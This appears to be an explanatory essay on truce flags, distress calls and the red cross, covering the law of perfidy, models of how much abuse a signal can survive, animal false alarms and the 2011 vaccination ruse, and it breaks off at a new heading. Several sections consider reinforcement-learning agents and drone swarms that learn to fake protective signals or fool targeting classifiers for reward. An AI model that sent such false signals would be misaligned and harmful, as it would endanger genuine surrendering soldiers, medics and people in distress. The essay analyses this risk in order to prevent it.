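# Training AI agents not to exploit truce flags, distress calls and protected markers

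## What makes a signal depend on everyone's restraint?

A protective signal is a request for restraint or help, such as a white flag, a radio distress call or a red cross on a hospital roof. These signals are very easy to produce, so people in trouble can use them at once, but so can people who are only pretending. They work because most senders are honest, so receivers mostly believe them. A software agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, may weaken that trust. If its training rewards success at a task, and a false signal helps with the task, the agent may learn to send false signals. People who later need restraint or help are then less likely to be believed.

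In *Misuse of established indicators*, the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work on international law in cyberspace, groups the white flag, the red cross and recognised distress signals under a single wartime ban on improper use.

### A flag, a call and a cross

A soldier who raises a white flag asks the enemy to hold fire, usually in order to negotiate or surrender. The enemy takes a risk by agreeing, since troops who stop shooting and come forward to take prisoners are easy targets. In March 2003 the Pentagon accused Iraqi forces of exploiting this by sending out men with white flags, or dressed as civilians, to draw American and allied troops into ambushes. *Iraq Flouting Laws of War, Geneva Conventions* (Garamone, 2003), an article from the American military's press service, explained that the law forbids such tricks because the troops who face them would be "loath to accept surrenders"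 afterwards. The ambushers gained one attack, but other Iraqi soldiers who really wanted to surrender were likely to suffer for it. If enough surrenders are refused, according to Buchan's *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, fighters have no incentive to give up, so they fight to the death and the war lasts longer.

Anyone who receives a distress call at sea has a legal duty to act on it. The International Maritime Organization's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), the navigation chapter of the main treaty on ship safety, requires the master of any ship able to help to go to people in distress "with all speed". A master who does not go must record the reason in the ship's log. The 2002 text applies this duty to a "signal", while the more recent wording in *SOLAS V regulations*, a guide from Britain's Royal Yachting Association (RYA), uses the broader term "information" and covers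 any source. A short radio message can therefore send other ships a long way into bad weather.

*Mayday Hoaxes*, in the boating magazine PropTalk, describes a caller who told the US Coast Guard that he had three feet of water on his bridge. The command centre in New York sent two boat crews and seven helicopters and planes to search 638 square miles, while some 200 emergency workers prepared to receive casualties ashore. After five hours the Coast Guard concluded that the call was a hoax. The search had cost $318,000, and nobody ever found the caller. It is unclear what he gained, but for those five hours the boats and aircraft were not free to help anyone else. A false mayday can hurt honest callers by tying up rescuers and, later, by making them slower to believe real calls.

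The red cross is a permanent request of the same kind. *Emblems of Humanity* (2026), a leaflet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the emblem means parties to a war must never attack the people, vehicles and buildings that display it. Military medical services may use it for protection, and so may civilian hospitals with their government's express authorisation. An army that spares a marked building gives up the chance to strike whatever is inside, and if the building hides weapons, that restraint puts the army's own soldiers at risk. The diplomats who adopted the sign in 1864 needed something simple, recognisable from a distance, known to everyone and always identical. These properties help the sign work under fire, but they also make it very easy to copy.

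*Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, points out that protection comes from the law rather than the emblem, so a hospital without a red cross is protected too. The emblem only helps soldiers recognise what they must spare. That help depends on trust, and the paper argues that anyone who displays the emblem after losing the right to it lowers its value both on that occasion and in future.

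A sender uses a truce flag, a distress call or a protected marker such as the red cross to ask for restraint or help. The receiver cannot check the request in time and takes a risk by granting it. Someone who fakes the signal gains once, but gives receivers more reason to doubt honest senders later. The people harmed are usually strangers to the faker and often never learn why nobody believed them.

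### How far the pasture comparison goes

The standard example of this problem is a common pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so the herders overgraze, even though all of them would be better off with fewer animals. Protective signals create the same incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false mayday is worth 10 points to the faker, that it lowers the chance of rescue for each of the next 200 honest callers by one percentage point, and that a rescue is worth 100 points. Each caller then loses one point on average, for a total of 200. Even if the faker expects to be one of those callers, it loses only one point itself and still gains nine overall.

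In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese explain why international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits conduct in war, protects certain signs. In their account, people at war saw that deception helps in the short run but that unlimited deception leaves everyone worse off, so they agreed not to use a few symbols to deceive. Kwik and Wiese worry that an AI system might recognize the short-run gain but not the wider harm.

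Unlike grazing on a shared pasture, which uses up grass however considerate the herder is, making an honest distress call does not weaken the signal. Nobody has to ration honest use, so the only restraint the convention needs is that nobody lies.

Abuse of a signal uses up receivers' belief in it, but that belief can be rebuilt. Unlike overgrazed grass, which recovers when the animals stay away, belief recovers through use, because each time receivers honour an honest signal and come to no harm, they have more reason to honour the next one. Receivers who have stopped honouring the signal altogether no longer get this evidence. Soldiers who fire on every white flag never find out which ones were genuine, so their distrust can outlast the cheating that caused it.

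### Faking and ignoring

A sender can break one of these conventions by faking the signal, such as by raising a white flag without meaning to stop fighting, and a receiver can break it by ignoring a genuine signal, such as by shelling a real hospital. Faking is the main subject here because a reward-seeking agent might discover that it is useful. Ignoring genuine signals matters because faking usually leads to it.

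The ICRC says misuse may endanger the whole system of protection, because warring parties may stop trusting the emblem. Garamone makes the same prediction about surrenders under the white flag. Both statements come from institutions with a stake in the rule, and neither includes a measurement of how much trust a given amount of faking destroys. The mechanism is still easy to believe, since a soldier who has lost friends to a false surrender has a reason to shoot sooner next time.

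Receivers also ignore signals when no faking has provoked them to. *Care in the crosshairs*, a report on violence against health care during 2025, recorded 790 incidents that damaged or destroyed hospitals, and the killing of 455 health workers. It adds that some attackers target hospitals and health workers deliberately. Such attacks can lead honest senders to stop using the signal. Chatham House reports that after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff in Afghanistan, Danish forces there recommended that medics not display the emblem at all, judging them and their patients safer without it. In some recent wars, armies and medical organisations have left their facilities unmarked for fear that the red cross was attracting fire. A convention can therefore fail even if every sender is truthful, and training senders to be honest would not have helped those medics.

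False use of a protective signal means sending it when the condition it stands for does not hold, whether or not the sender is lying. At sea, accidents seem to account for much of it. The IMO's *Guidelines for the Avoidance of False Distress Alerts* (2022) report a "rising number" of such alerts, and most of their advice is about covering switches, registering beacons and training crews properly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard raises awareness of hoaxes amid false distress calls* (2026) reports that the service received 156 false distress calls on the Great Lakes between October 2025 and mid-July 2026 and had confirmed three as hoaxes. Some of the other 153 may have been hoaxes that nobody could prove. A rescuer who finds empty water loses the same hours whether the caller lied or pressed a button by accident, and deliberate fakers further weaken trust that careless users are already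 eroding.

### How agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations from a real or simulated environment and responds with actions. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is now usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. From time to time the environment returns a reward, a number the designers chose to represent success. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single battle in a war game, after which the environment resets. Over many episodes, training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

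More exactly, the usual aim is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum ends with the episode, so it leaves out any later effects, and it also leaves out effects on others.

An agent that only repeated what had already worked would miss better options, so training also makes it try other actions, often at random, which is called exploration. An agent with no notion of a truce could learn this way to raise a white flag in a simulated battle, because when it tried doing so, the other side stopped firing and its score went up.

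How long the trick keeps working depends on whether the receiver adapts. A fixed receiver responds the same way throughout the sender's training, however many false flags it sees, so the sender cannot learn that abuse spoils the signal. An adaptive receiver also learns, and may stop honouring flags once false ones have done it enough harm. Even then, a self-interested sender, one trained only on its own reward, learns from this distrust only if it affects that same agent before the episode ends. Kwik and Wiese have reinforcement learning in mind when they warn that a cyber-defence program could teach itself to pose as the Red Cross.

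Agents built on language models reach the same point after more stages of training. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which teaches it much about law, war and seamanship. They then train it on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human ratings, from another model that grades answers against written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and let it work in a loop, reading the result of each action before writing the next. Unlike the novice in the war game, such a model has probably read what a red cross means before it receives any reward. It can often recite the rule against faking one, but it has also read that the sign keeps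 attackers away.

### The problem

An agent with no malice and no concept of deception can still send a protective signal when the condition behind it does not hold. Doing so raises the agent's own reward by some amount g, but it also makes receivers less willing to honour the signal in future, which harms other senders by a total of L. The agent's reward usually leaves out L. When L is larger than g, as in the mayday example, where g is 10 points and L is 200, the agent does net harm even though its measured reward rises.

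Designers rarely leave this harm out of a reward deliberately. They write the reward to capture the task at hand, and a castaway who calls for help next month is not part of that task. The harm is also hard to estimate because it is spread thinly over people nobody can name in advance. American law tries to hold human hoaxers accountable for it. According to the Coast Guard, a hoaxer who sets off a needless rescue faces up to ten years in prison and must repay everything the service spent as a result. An AI agent faces no comparable penalty unless someone writes one into its reward function.

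A signal can remain useful even when some people abuse it, so the idea that its worth depends on everyone's restraint is an idealisation. The legal scholar Watts gives the strongest version of that idea in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, writing that even one instance of perfidy (roughly, inviting an enemy's trust in legal protection in order to betray it) "can permanently compromise" humane dealings between enemies. That may be possible, but often the damage is not permanent. BreakingNews.ie reported that, just after the false surrenders of 2003, an American general said US forces would go on accepting Iraqi surrenders. This was a statement of policy, and frightened soldiers may not have followed it. The Great Lakes provide stronger evidence, because the Coast Guard there receives 187 false calls in an average year and still tells boaters in trouble to call on channel 16.

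Signals evidently survive some abuse, until the share of false signals passes a tolerance threshold beyond which receivers no longer benefit from honouring them. This is less reassuring for trained agents than for people, because human cheats are mostly scattered individuals with their own reasons to lie, while a developer may run thousands of copies of one policy. If that policy has learned to fake a distress call, every copy has learned it.

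## Why does the law of war forbid a false truce flag and allow an ambush?

The law of war permits most of the deception soldiers use against each other. A platoon may cover itself with branches, wait beside a road and open fire on a column that never saw it. If the same platoon raises a white flag, lets the enemy walk forward to accept its surrender and then opens fire, it has committed a war crime. Both attacks kill people by surprise, but the ambush works because the column failed to spot the platoon, while the false surrender works because the enemy followed the law. Lawyers call the ambush a ruse and the false surrender perfidy.

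### What makes a deception perfidious

The current definition comes from *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty on wars between states that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United Nations counted 174 member states in October 2020. The United States and Israel have stayed out, but according to Price (2020), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, lawyers generally accept the definition as customary law, which binds states that never signed the treaty. Under Article 37, an act breaks the ban if it meets four conditions:

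1. It invites the enemy's confidence.
2. The confidence concerns legal protection: the enemy believes that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it.
3. Whoever performs the act intends to betray that confidence.
4. An enemy dies, suffers injury or falls into captivity as a result.

The second condition excludes most lies. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* explains that a protection does not count if it rests only on morality or on another body of law. An officer who swears on his honour that his guns are empty has lied, but the law of war does not require the enemy to spare him because of his oath. The third condition concerns the sender's purpose. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then panics and grabs a rifle, loses his protection but does not meet this condition, because he did not raise his hands to betray anyone.

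The ban can apply even when the person deceived is not the person killed. Price takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an international expert group's study of how the law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy that it will surrender at a certain place in a few days, then ambushes the troops who come to accept. Those troops may never have heard of the email, but it is enough that it deceived whoever sent them.

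Article 37 gives examples of perfidy: pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce or to surrender, feigning wounds or sickness, posing as a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state. The ICRC's version of the list adds improper use of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. Article 37 also lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. An enemy may waste a missile on a dummy tank, but the tank gives him no legal reason to hold his fire.

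Other articles prohibit some deceptions that Article 37 does not.

| Act | Does it break the perfidy ban? | Does it break another rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding under camouflage, then attacking | No | No |
| Raising a white flag, then shooting the soldiers who come forward | Yes | Yes, misuse of the truce flag |
| Raising a white flag only to gain time | No, because nobody comes to harm | Yes, misuse of the truce flag |
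| Painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry | Only if the betrayal leads to death, injury or capture | Yes, emblem misuse |
| Posing as a civilian, then shooting a sentry | Yes | Possibly, the duty to stand out from civilians |

### Why the law does not simply ban deception

An army that loses men to camouflage can post more sentries and buy better cameras. This extra vigilance is a burden, but it endangers nobody the law protects. An army can protect itself from false surrenders only by distrusting later ones, which endangers soldiers who are really surrendering. The law therefore lets soldiers exploit each other's carelessness, but forbids tricks that the enemy would naturally guard against by no longer sparing people.

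Price thinks the rule has two purposes. It keeps some channel open for enemies to talk, so that a war can end before one side has annihilated the other. It also assures soldiers that nobody may lawfully use their respect for civilians and other protected people to kill them, which he thinks is the more important purpose. On this account, Article 37 protects the deceived soldier partly to keep certain signals reliable.

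The older rules relied more on honour. Price traces the first written bans to the Lieber Code, the Union army's 1863 instructions during the American Civil War, which condemned "clandestine or treacherous attempts to injure an enemy". The Brussels Declaration of 1874 referred to "murder by treachery" and the Oxford Manual of 1880 to "perfidious, unjust, or tyrannical acts". The Hague Regulations of 1907, which still apply, forbid soldiers to kill or wound "treacherously", while Article 24 permits ruses. But a soldier had little except his sense of fair play to help him judge whether a particular trick was treacherous. The 1977 definition gave him a firmer test by tying perfidy to a belief about legal protection.

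Watts thinks that states gave up too much for this clarity. In his view, they took a word that everyone understood to mean the betrayal of trust and made it a narrow technical term. That may help prosecutors, but it draws attention away from good faith between enemies. The ICRC had also wanted a broader rule but, according to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, could not win enough support for an absolute ban on perfidy.

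### How much harm does perfidy require?

The fourth condition shows this narrowing most clearly. Price points out that if a small party walks out under a flag of truce solely to delay the enemy, this fits the treaty's definition of perfidy but does not break the ban on it, because nobody is killed, injured or captured. The same seems true if the party opens fire and every shot misses. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023) argues for punishing such attempts so that the rule deters more. The Cyber Law Toolkit notes that the rule also does not cover saboteurs who destroy equipment by perfidious means without hurting anyone.

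States also disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. The Protocol's ban does, and the ICRC regards that as customary law, but under the American military's legal manual, inviting false confidence to take prisoners may be lawful. The Case Matrix Network, a legal database on international crimes, reproduces a commentary on the International Criminal Court's statute under which perfidious acts are crimes only if they kill or wound. In July 2008 Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers flew to a guerrilla camp, freed 15 hostages and seized two of the captors without firing a shot. On the American reading, the capture would not make the operation perfidy, but on the ICRC's reading it could. One of the soldiers wore a red cross emblem, which was improper on either reading, and Colombia's president later apologised for it.

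A threshold of harm seems odd if the aim is to keep signals reliable, because soldiers who are shot at from under a white flag will trust the next one less even if nobody is hit. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on criminal trials, where a court must link a specific injury to a specific person. The separate rules on flags and emblems then provide much of the protection for trust.

### The trouble with looking like a civilian

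Civilians have no emblem, and an enemy recognises them by their lack of uniforms and weapons, so a fighter can pass as a civilian just by changing his clothes. A flat ban on this would make almost every guerrilla guilty of perfidy, so Article 44 of the Protocol sets out a compromise. It requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, a fighter keeps his legal status and does not commit perfidy if he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. In such fighting, a guerrilla may wear a farmer's coat if he carries his rifle in his hands, but he may not hide the rifle under the coat until he is close enough to kill.

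This distinction is much harder to apply on computer networks. A soldier may camouflage himself against a city wall but may not pose as a civilian in the street. Price argues that the two rarely differ online, because the background consists of civilian traffic. Private companies own over 90 percent of the networks, so a hidden military program will nearly always look like a civilian one. Kwik and Wiese conclude that it is probably lawful for a program to disguise a military network as a civilian one for purely defensive purposes, since the ban on feigning civilian status applies mainly when someone uses the disguise to kill, injure or capture. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, a law-journal article, argues that the present law fails in its purpose, which is to stop malicious claims to legal protection from eroding that protection.

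Article 39 forbids any use of the flags and uniforms of neutral states, but it forbids using the enemy's only during attacks or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". Some states accept only the ban on using them during attacks. The weaker rule for enemy uniforms fits the rationale, because a soldier who mistakes an enemy for a comrade has made a serious error but has not relied on any protection that the law of war gives to the helpless.

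### Emblem misuse needs no victim

Article 38 forbids "improper use" of the red cross, the red crescent and the other signs that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol establish. The ban applies whether or not the misuse betrays anyone's confidence or causes injury. *Misuse (of the emblem)*, by the ICRC, defines misuse as any use that the law does not expressly authorise. An ammunition lorry with a red cross on its side therefore breaks the rule even if the enemy never sees it. Article 53 of the First Geneva Convention, which the ICRC's *Emblem* reproduces, also applies to private companies that use the sign or an imitation of it, "whatever the object of such use".

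This strictness makes the rule easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove what the driver of the lorry was thinking or that the painted sign led to a death. It also makes sense because the sign depends on trust, which even innocent misuse erodes.

A reinforcement learning agent may have nothing that a court would recognise as an intention to betray. Kwik and Wiese worry that a cyber-defence program could learn to pose as the Red Cross. They conclude that such a program would still break Article 38, even if its operators neither wanted nor foresaw the trick, and whether it fooled a person or another program. They cite Bothe and colleagues, who find a breach in their commentary on the Protocol "whether or not deception was consummated".

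That quotation shows that the deception need not succeed, but it is less clear that it need not be intended. The wording of Article 38 adds a further difficulty. Its ban on improper use of the red cross has no requirement of intent or knowledge, but a separate sentence makes it unlawful only to "misuse deliberately" the flag of truce and other internationally recognised signals. On a literal reading, an agent that uses a false red cross without anyone intending it puts its operators in breach of the Protocol, while one that uses a false white flag in the same way may not. The Hague Regulations partly close this gap, because their ban on improper use of a truce flag lacks the word "deliberately". The argument for liability without intent is therefore strong for the red cross and weaker for the white flag.

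Breaking the rule is not always a crime. The Case Matrix Network explains that the International Criminal Court can punish misuse of a truce flag only if it leads to death or serious injury. If an agent fakes a protective signal and hurts nobody, the state may be in breach of its obligations while no one can be prosecuted.

### Can someone betray a machine?

So far the deceived party has been a person, but armies increasingly let software decide, or help to decide, what is a lawful target. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, Lieber Institute, 2026) considers whether tricking that software can be perfidy. In its hypothetical case, a surveillance system picks up humanitarian transponder codes from a convoy at dusk, matches the vehicles to a registry of protected units and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the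 weapons, accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the convoy, which has no humans in it, releases armed drones that cause casualties among the defenders.

White, Kwik and Velenczei think that Article 37 already covers AI-to-AI perfidy, in which people make one system simulate protected status, aim the simulation at the way an enemy system recognises that status, cause that system to hold back, and then exploit the pause to harm humans. Perfidy involves inviting an adversary's confidence, which software does not have, so they propose a functional test of reliance based on what the enemy system did because of the signal. On their account, a system that classified a target as protected and therefore called off an otherwise lawful attack relied on the signal in the legally relevant sense.

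Price disagrees, arguing that only a human can be the victim of perfidious deception. He relies mainly on the wording of the law. An "adversary" is a person or a group of people, the article refers to leading "him to believe", and both American law and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Computers, he argues, process information but have no beliefs. He also thinks it would be a mistake to extend the rule to machines. Other rules already protect medical computers and forbid misuse of emblems, and because everything online looks civilian, a ban on deceiving machines could outlaw much ordinary cyber warfare.

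In Price's central example, an enemy sends malicious code to the pacemakers of senior officers. The devices accept it as an update from their civilian manufacturer, and several officers die. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought this would be perfidy. A minority disagreed because, in their words, "confidence presupposes human involvement", and Price sides with them.

A pacemaker that accepts an update makes no decision about whom the law protects, while the targeting system holds fire because it classifies the convoy as medical. One can therefore agree with Price about the pacemaker and with White, Kwik and Velenczei about the convoy. If an officer reads "medical" on the screen and approves the decision, the trick has deceived a human and also meets Price's test, so the two accounts disagree only when the software decides alone.

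Even there, emblem rules cover the obvious cases, because a false medical code may be unlawful whoever receives it. The functional account adds most when no human would recognise the signal. Image classifiers and similar systems learn statistical patterns, and an attacker may find an input that looks like random noise to a person but that the enemy's system labels as a medical convoy. White, Kwik and Velenczei still count this as perfidy, although nobody has displayed an emblem and no human has believed anything, if the attacker designed the noise to obtain protection and then exploited that protection.

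The best reason White, Kwik and Velenczei give for reading the law this way is what they call the compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army builds its systems to spare protected people, the more it exposes itself to an enemy who imitates them. If such imitation were lawful, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems less responsive to protective signals, and real ambulances would be in more danger. White, Kwik and Velenczei offer no case in which an army has done this, but the same incentive leads soldiers to distrust white flags. Their argument answers Price's claim that deceiving a machine does not affect the interests the rule protects.

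An enemy can probe a system that applies a rule consistently until he knows exactly what makes it hold fire, then use the same trick across a whole fleet. This weakens the argument that machines should resist perfidy better than people do because they feel no pity for a man who is only pretending to be wounded, though White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that there is something in it.

### When nobody intended the trick

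The functional account addresses the receiver's mind but does not establish the sender's intent. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their definition to deliberate bad faith by the people who design or operate a system. They leave open what the law should do when a system finds a perfidious tactic by itself, and whether recklessness or a failure to foresee the tactic should be enough for liability.

Suppose a navy trains a swarm of drones in simulation, and the swarm learns to broadcast a medical code before it attacks. If the engineers notice this in the test records and deploy the swarm anyway, they are responsible for the trick, and it is little defence that the swarm found it by trial and error. If they never looked, Article 37 is a poor fit, because carelessness is not an intent to betray. Article 38 may still apply, since the code is a protected signal. The main gap in the law appears if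 the swarm has learned to imitate civilian traffic, or to emit noise that the enemy's classifier mistakes for an ambulance. Then there is no protected sign to misuse and no human who meant to betray, and people may die without a clear breach of either article.

A rule that excuses states for not knowing what their agents have learned gives them a reason not to check. A state that tests its agents thoroughly may find the trick and become responsible for it, while one that tests carelessly can call the same attack an unforeseen product of learning. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect claims of this kind, and note that checking them would probably require forensic access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices, which a state at war is unlikely to give its enemy. Holding states and developers responsible for what they should have foreseen would remove that incentive. Lawyers have now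 described the danger in print, so it is becoming difficult to call it unforeseeable.

Article 36 of the Protocol imposes a duty that applies before anyone gets hurt. When states develop or adopt a new weapon or method of warfare, they must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For a learning agent, a serious review would have to test whether the agent sends false signals in situations where doing so would give it an advantage. The review loses much of its value if the agent keeps learning afterwards. Chatham House similarly argues that prosecutions may deter misuse of the red cross but deal with past violations, so states must also supervise how people use the emblem.

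Article 38 is easier for developers to turn into a test for an agent than Article 37. To apply Article 37, they would have to decide what the agent intended and wait to see whom it harmed. For Article 38's rule on the red cross, they need to know only whether the agent displayed the sign and whether it had the right to, and they can record both in a simulation.

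## How much abuse can a signal survive?

If Watts is right that one act of perfidy can do permanent damage, the first false white flag of a war might stop soldiers from believing later ones. Whether it does should depend on what soldiers gain by accepting real surrenders, what they lose to false ones, and how common the false ones are.

### The tolerance threshold

Suppose a receiver cannot tell true signals from false ones. It gains b by honouring a true signal rather than ignoring it, and loses c by honouring a false one. If a share q of signals is false, the receiver gains (1 − q)b − qc on average by honouring a signal. This is positive as long as q is below the tolerance threshold, b/(b + c).

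Suppose the receiver of a white flag gains b = 1 from a real surrender and loses c = 9 in an ambush. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Suppose also that honest senders raise 90 flags in each round of fighting.

| False flags | False share | Receiver's total gain from honouring every flag | Does honouring pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90 | Yes |
| 5 | 5.3% | 45 | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | Indifferent |
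| 11 | 10.9% | −9 | No |

The first ten false flags harm only the receiver. With the eleventh, the receiver loses more than it gains by honouring flags, so it stops, and all 90 honest senders lose their protection at once. The eleventh false flag therefore does far more harm than the first, even though the act is the same.

The number of false signals a receiver can tolerate equals the number of honest ones multiplied by b/c. With only nine honest flags a round instead of 90, one false flag makes the receiver indifferent between honouring flags and ignoring them, and a second makes the receiver stop honouring them. Watts's claim is therefore nearly true of a signal that is rare and dangerous to honour, but not of one that honest people use often. Honest senders who stop using a signal also make it more fragile. When Danish medics in Afghanistan stopped displaying the red cross, any false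 crosses became a larger share of those that remained.

### From a cliff to a slope

Real receivers would rarely all stop at the eleventh flag, because they differ in what they stand to lose. A soldier behind a wall risks less by accepting a surrender than one in an open field. If the share of false flags at which soldiers stop honouring them is spread evenly between 5 and 15 percent, half the soldiers will still honour flags when 10 percent are false, and another tenth of all the soldiers will stop with each further percentage point.

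Receivers also have to estimate the share of false signals from their own experience. Suppose all soldiers have the same 10 percent threshold, but each has met only ten flags and stops honouring them if two or more were false. When 5 percent of all flags are false, about 9 percent of soldiers will have met two or more by bad luck and will stop too early. When 15 percent are false, 54 percent of soldiers will still be honouring flags even though the false share is above their threshold.

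On this slope, even the first false flag may cost some honest sender his life, but no single flag destroys the convention.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, explain that a signal can remain stable despite much unreliable use when ignoring a true signal does great harm and responding to a false one does little. The harm from ignoring a true call counts towards b, because a receiver avoids it by honouring the call. To use an invented figure, if a rescue service considers saving a crew worth 99 wasted searches, its threshold is 99 percent, and one real emergency justifies answering 99 false calls. This may be why the Coast Guard still answers the radio on the Great Lakes despite so many false calls, although it also has a duty to do so. A wasted search does much more harm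 if it keeps a boat from someone who is drowning.

### Monkeys and birds that cry wolf

Biologists have tested these ideas on animals that give false alarms to get food. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) studied a group of 23 to 28 wild tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. In 321 experiments, Wheeler put pieces of banana on platforms hung from trees and watched one or two monkeys at a time. An alarm counted as deceptive only if there was no sign of a predator, no other monkey had called in the previous minute and the caller was not under attack. Low-ranking monkeys, which could not win the food by force, gave 24 of the 25 alarms that met these criteria. Neighbours fled in ten cases, and in seven of those the caller probably got more to eat.

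Wheeler notes that in earlier studies of birds, false alarms outnumbered real ones, yet listeners still regularly reacted. In the model, listeners can tolerate more than half of alarms being false only if b is larger than c. That is plausible for birds, since one that believes a false alarm loses a mouthful of food, while one that ignores a true alarm may be eaten.

The capuchins did become harder to fool where lies were common. In *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010), monkeys fled after 12 of 44 alarms in ordinary conditions (27.3 percent), but after 8 of 105 at the banana platforms (7.6 percent). They merely looked around after 25.0 and 21.9 percent of alarms, respectively, which is almost no change. This fits the model, because a monkey that flees may lose its place at the food, while one that glances around loses almost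 nothing, so glancing has a much higher tolerance threshold.

Another possible explanation is that monkeys competing over bananas pay less attention to everything. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt tested part of the question by playing recorded calls to capuchins when there was no food to fight over. The monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and to 10 of 12 calls that other capuchins had made at predators, mostly models, so they apparently could not hear the difference. Their response seems to depend on where they hear the call. But the experiment could not show whether they distrust alarms near food or ignore all signals there, and only distrust of alarms would be a defence against deception. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, found that golden snub-nosed monkeys also used false alarms, but responded to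 alarms more often when competition for food was high.

The clearest evidence that a false signal becomes less effective with repetition comes from fork-tailed drongos, African birds that scare other animals away from food and then steal it. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower et al., 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Stolen food made up 23 percent of what the drongos ate. Their victims tolerate the thefts partly because drongos also warn of real predators, which gives the victims more time to feed and less need to keep watch.

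The researchers then played alarms to 22 pied babblers, a frequent target of drongo theft, at 20-minute intervals. When a babbler heard the same type of call three times, it went back to its food sooner after the third. If the third call was of a different type, the babbler stayed away as long as before. Wild drongos exploit this by switching calls. Each has 9 to 32 alarm calls, many copied from other species, and they switched in 74 percent of 151 repeated attempts on the same target. They were more likely to switch after a failed attempt, and doing so made the next attempt more likely to succeed.

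The babblers therefore seem to have tolerated each call separately, which let one thief spread its false alarms over many calls. Flower and colleagues suggest that victims might eventually learn to ignore all the calls, or might recognise individual thieves and judge them by reputation. Siberian jays do something like the latter. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) found in playback experiments that breeding jays fled sooner and returned later after warnings from former members of their group than after warnings from neighbours or strangers. Neighbours are the birds that intrude and give false warnings to get at food.

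Animals probably tolerate more abuse of a signal than soldiers would. A capuchin that ignores a true alarm risks its own life, whereas a soldier who ignores a true white flag mainly risks an enemy's. Unless his commanders or his conscience make him value that life, his b is small, and he will accept only a small share of false surrenders.

### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

The best measurements of lost trust among people concern vaccination. Door-to-door vaccinators rely on parents to trust a stranger who has come to protect their child's health. In March 2011 the CIA exploited that trust in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad, where it suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound. It recruited a doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign, hoping to get DNA from children who lived there. The health workers he hired did not know the real purpose. The Guardian revealed the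 scheme on 11 July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban used the news to support their claims that vaccinators were spies and that polio drops sterilised Muslims.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) used survey records for 18,795 young children and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer could see it on the child's card. It compared children born after the revelation with children whose parents had mostly decided about vaccination before it. It then checked whether the vaccination gap between these groups was wider in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's message.

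For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, against an average of 42 percent. Across the vaccines studied, vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23 to 39 percent relative to those at the 10th. Polio cases also rose more where support was higher. Changes in the number of vaccination drives did not differ across districts, so vaccination rates likely fell because parents refused the vaccines.

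These figures compare districts, so they do not show the total fall in vaccination across Pakistan. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that propaganda, and not just the ruse itself, probably drove much of the effect. The declines were larger where fewer people followed or trusted the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse well. They were also larger for girls, who were a particular focus of the sterilisation rumour. In districts with little Islamist support, vaccination looked similar before and after the news.

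Polio campaigns took place every month in most districts, so one sham campaign could hardly have made the real share of false ones high enough to justify distrust. But parents act on what they believe that share to be, and the Taliban had told them that vaccinators in general might be spies. The sterilisation rumour also raised c, the harm parents expected if they trusted the wrong person. One well-publicised abuse can therefore do great damage if someone wants to persuade people that it is typical.

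### False surrenders in the Pacific War

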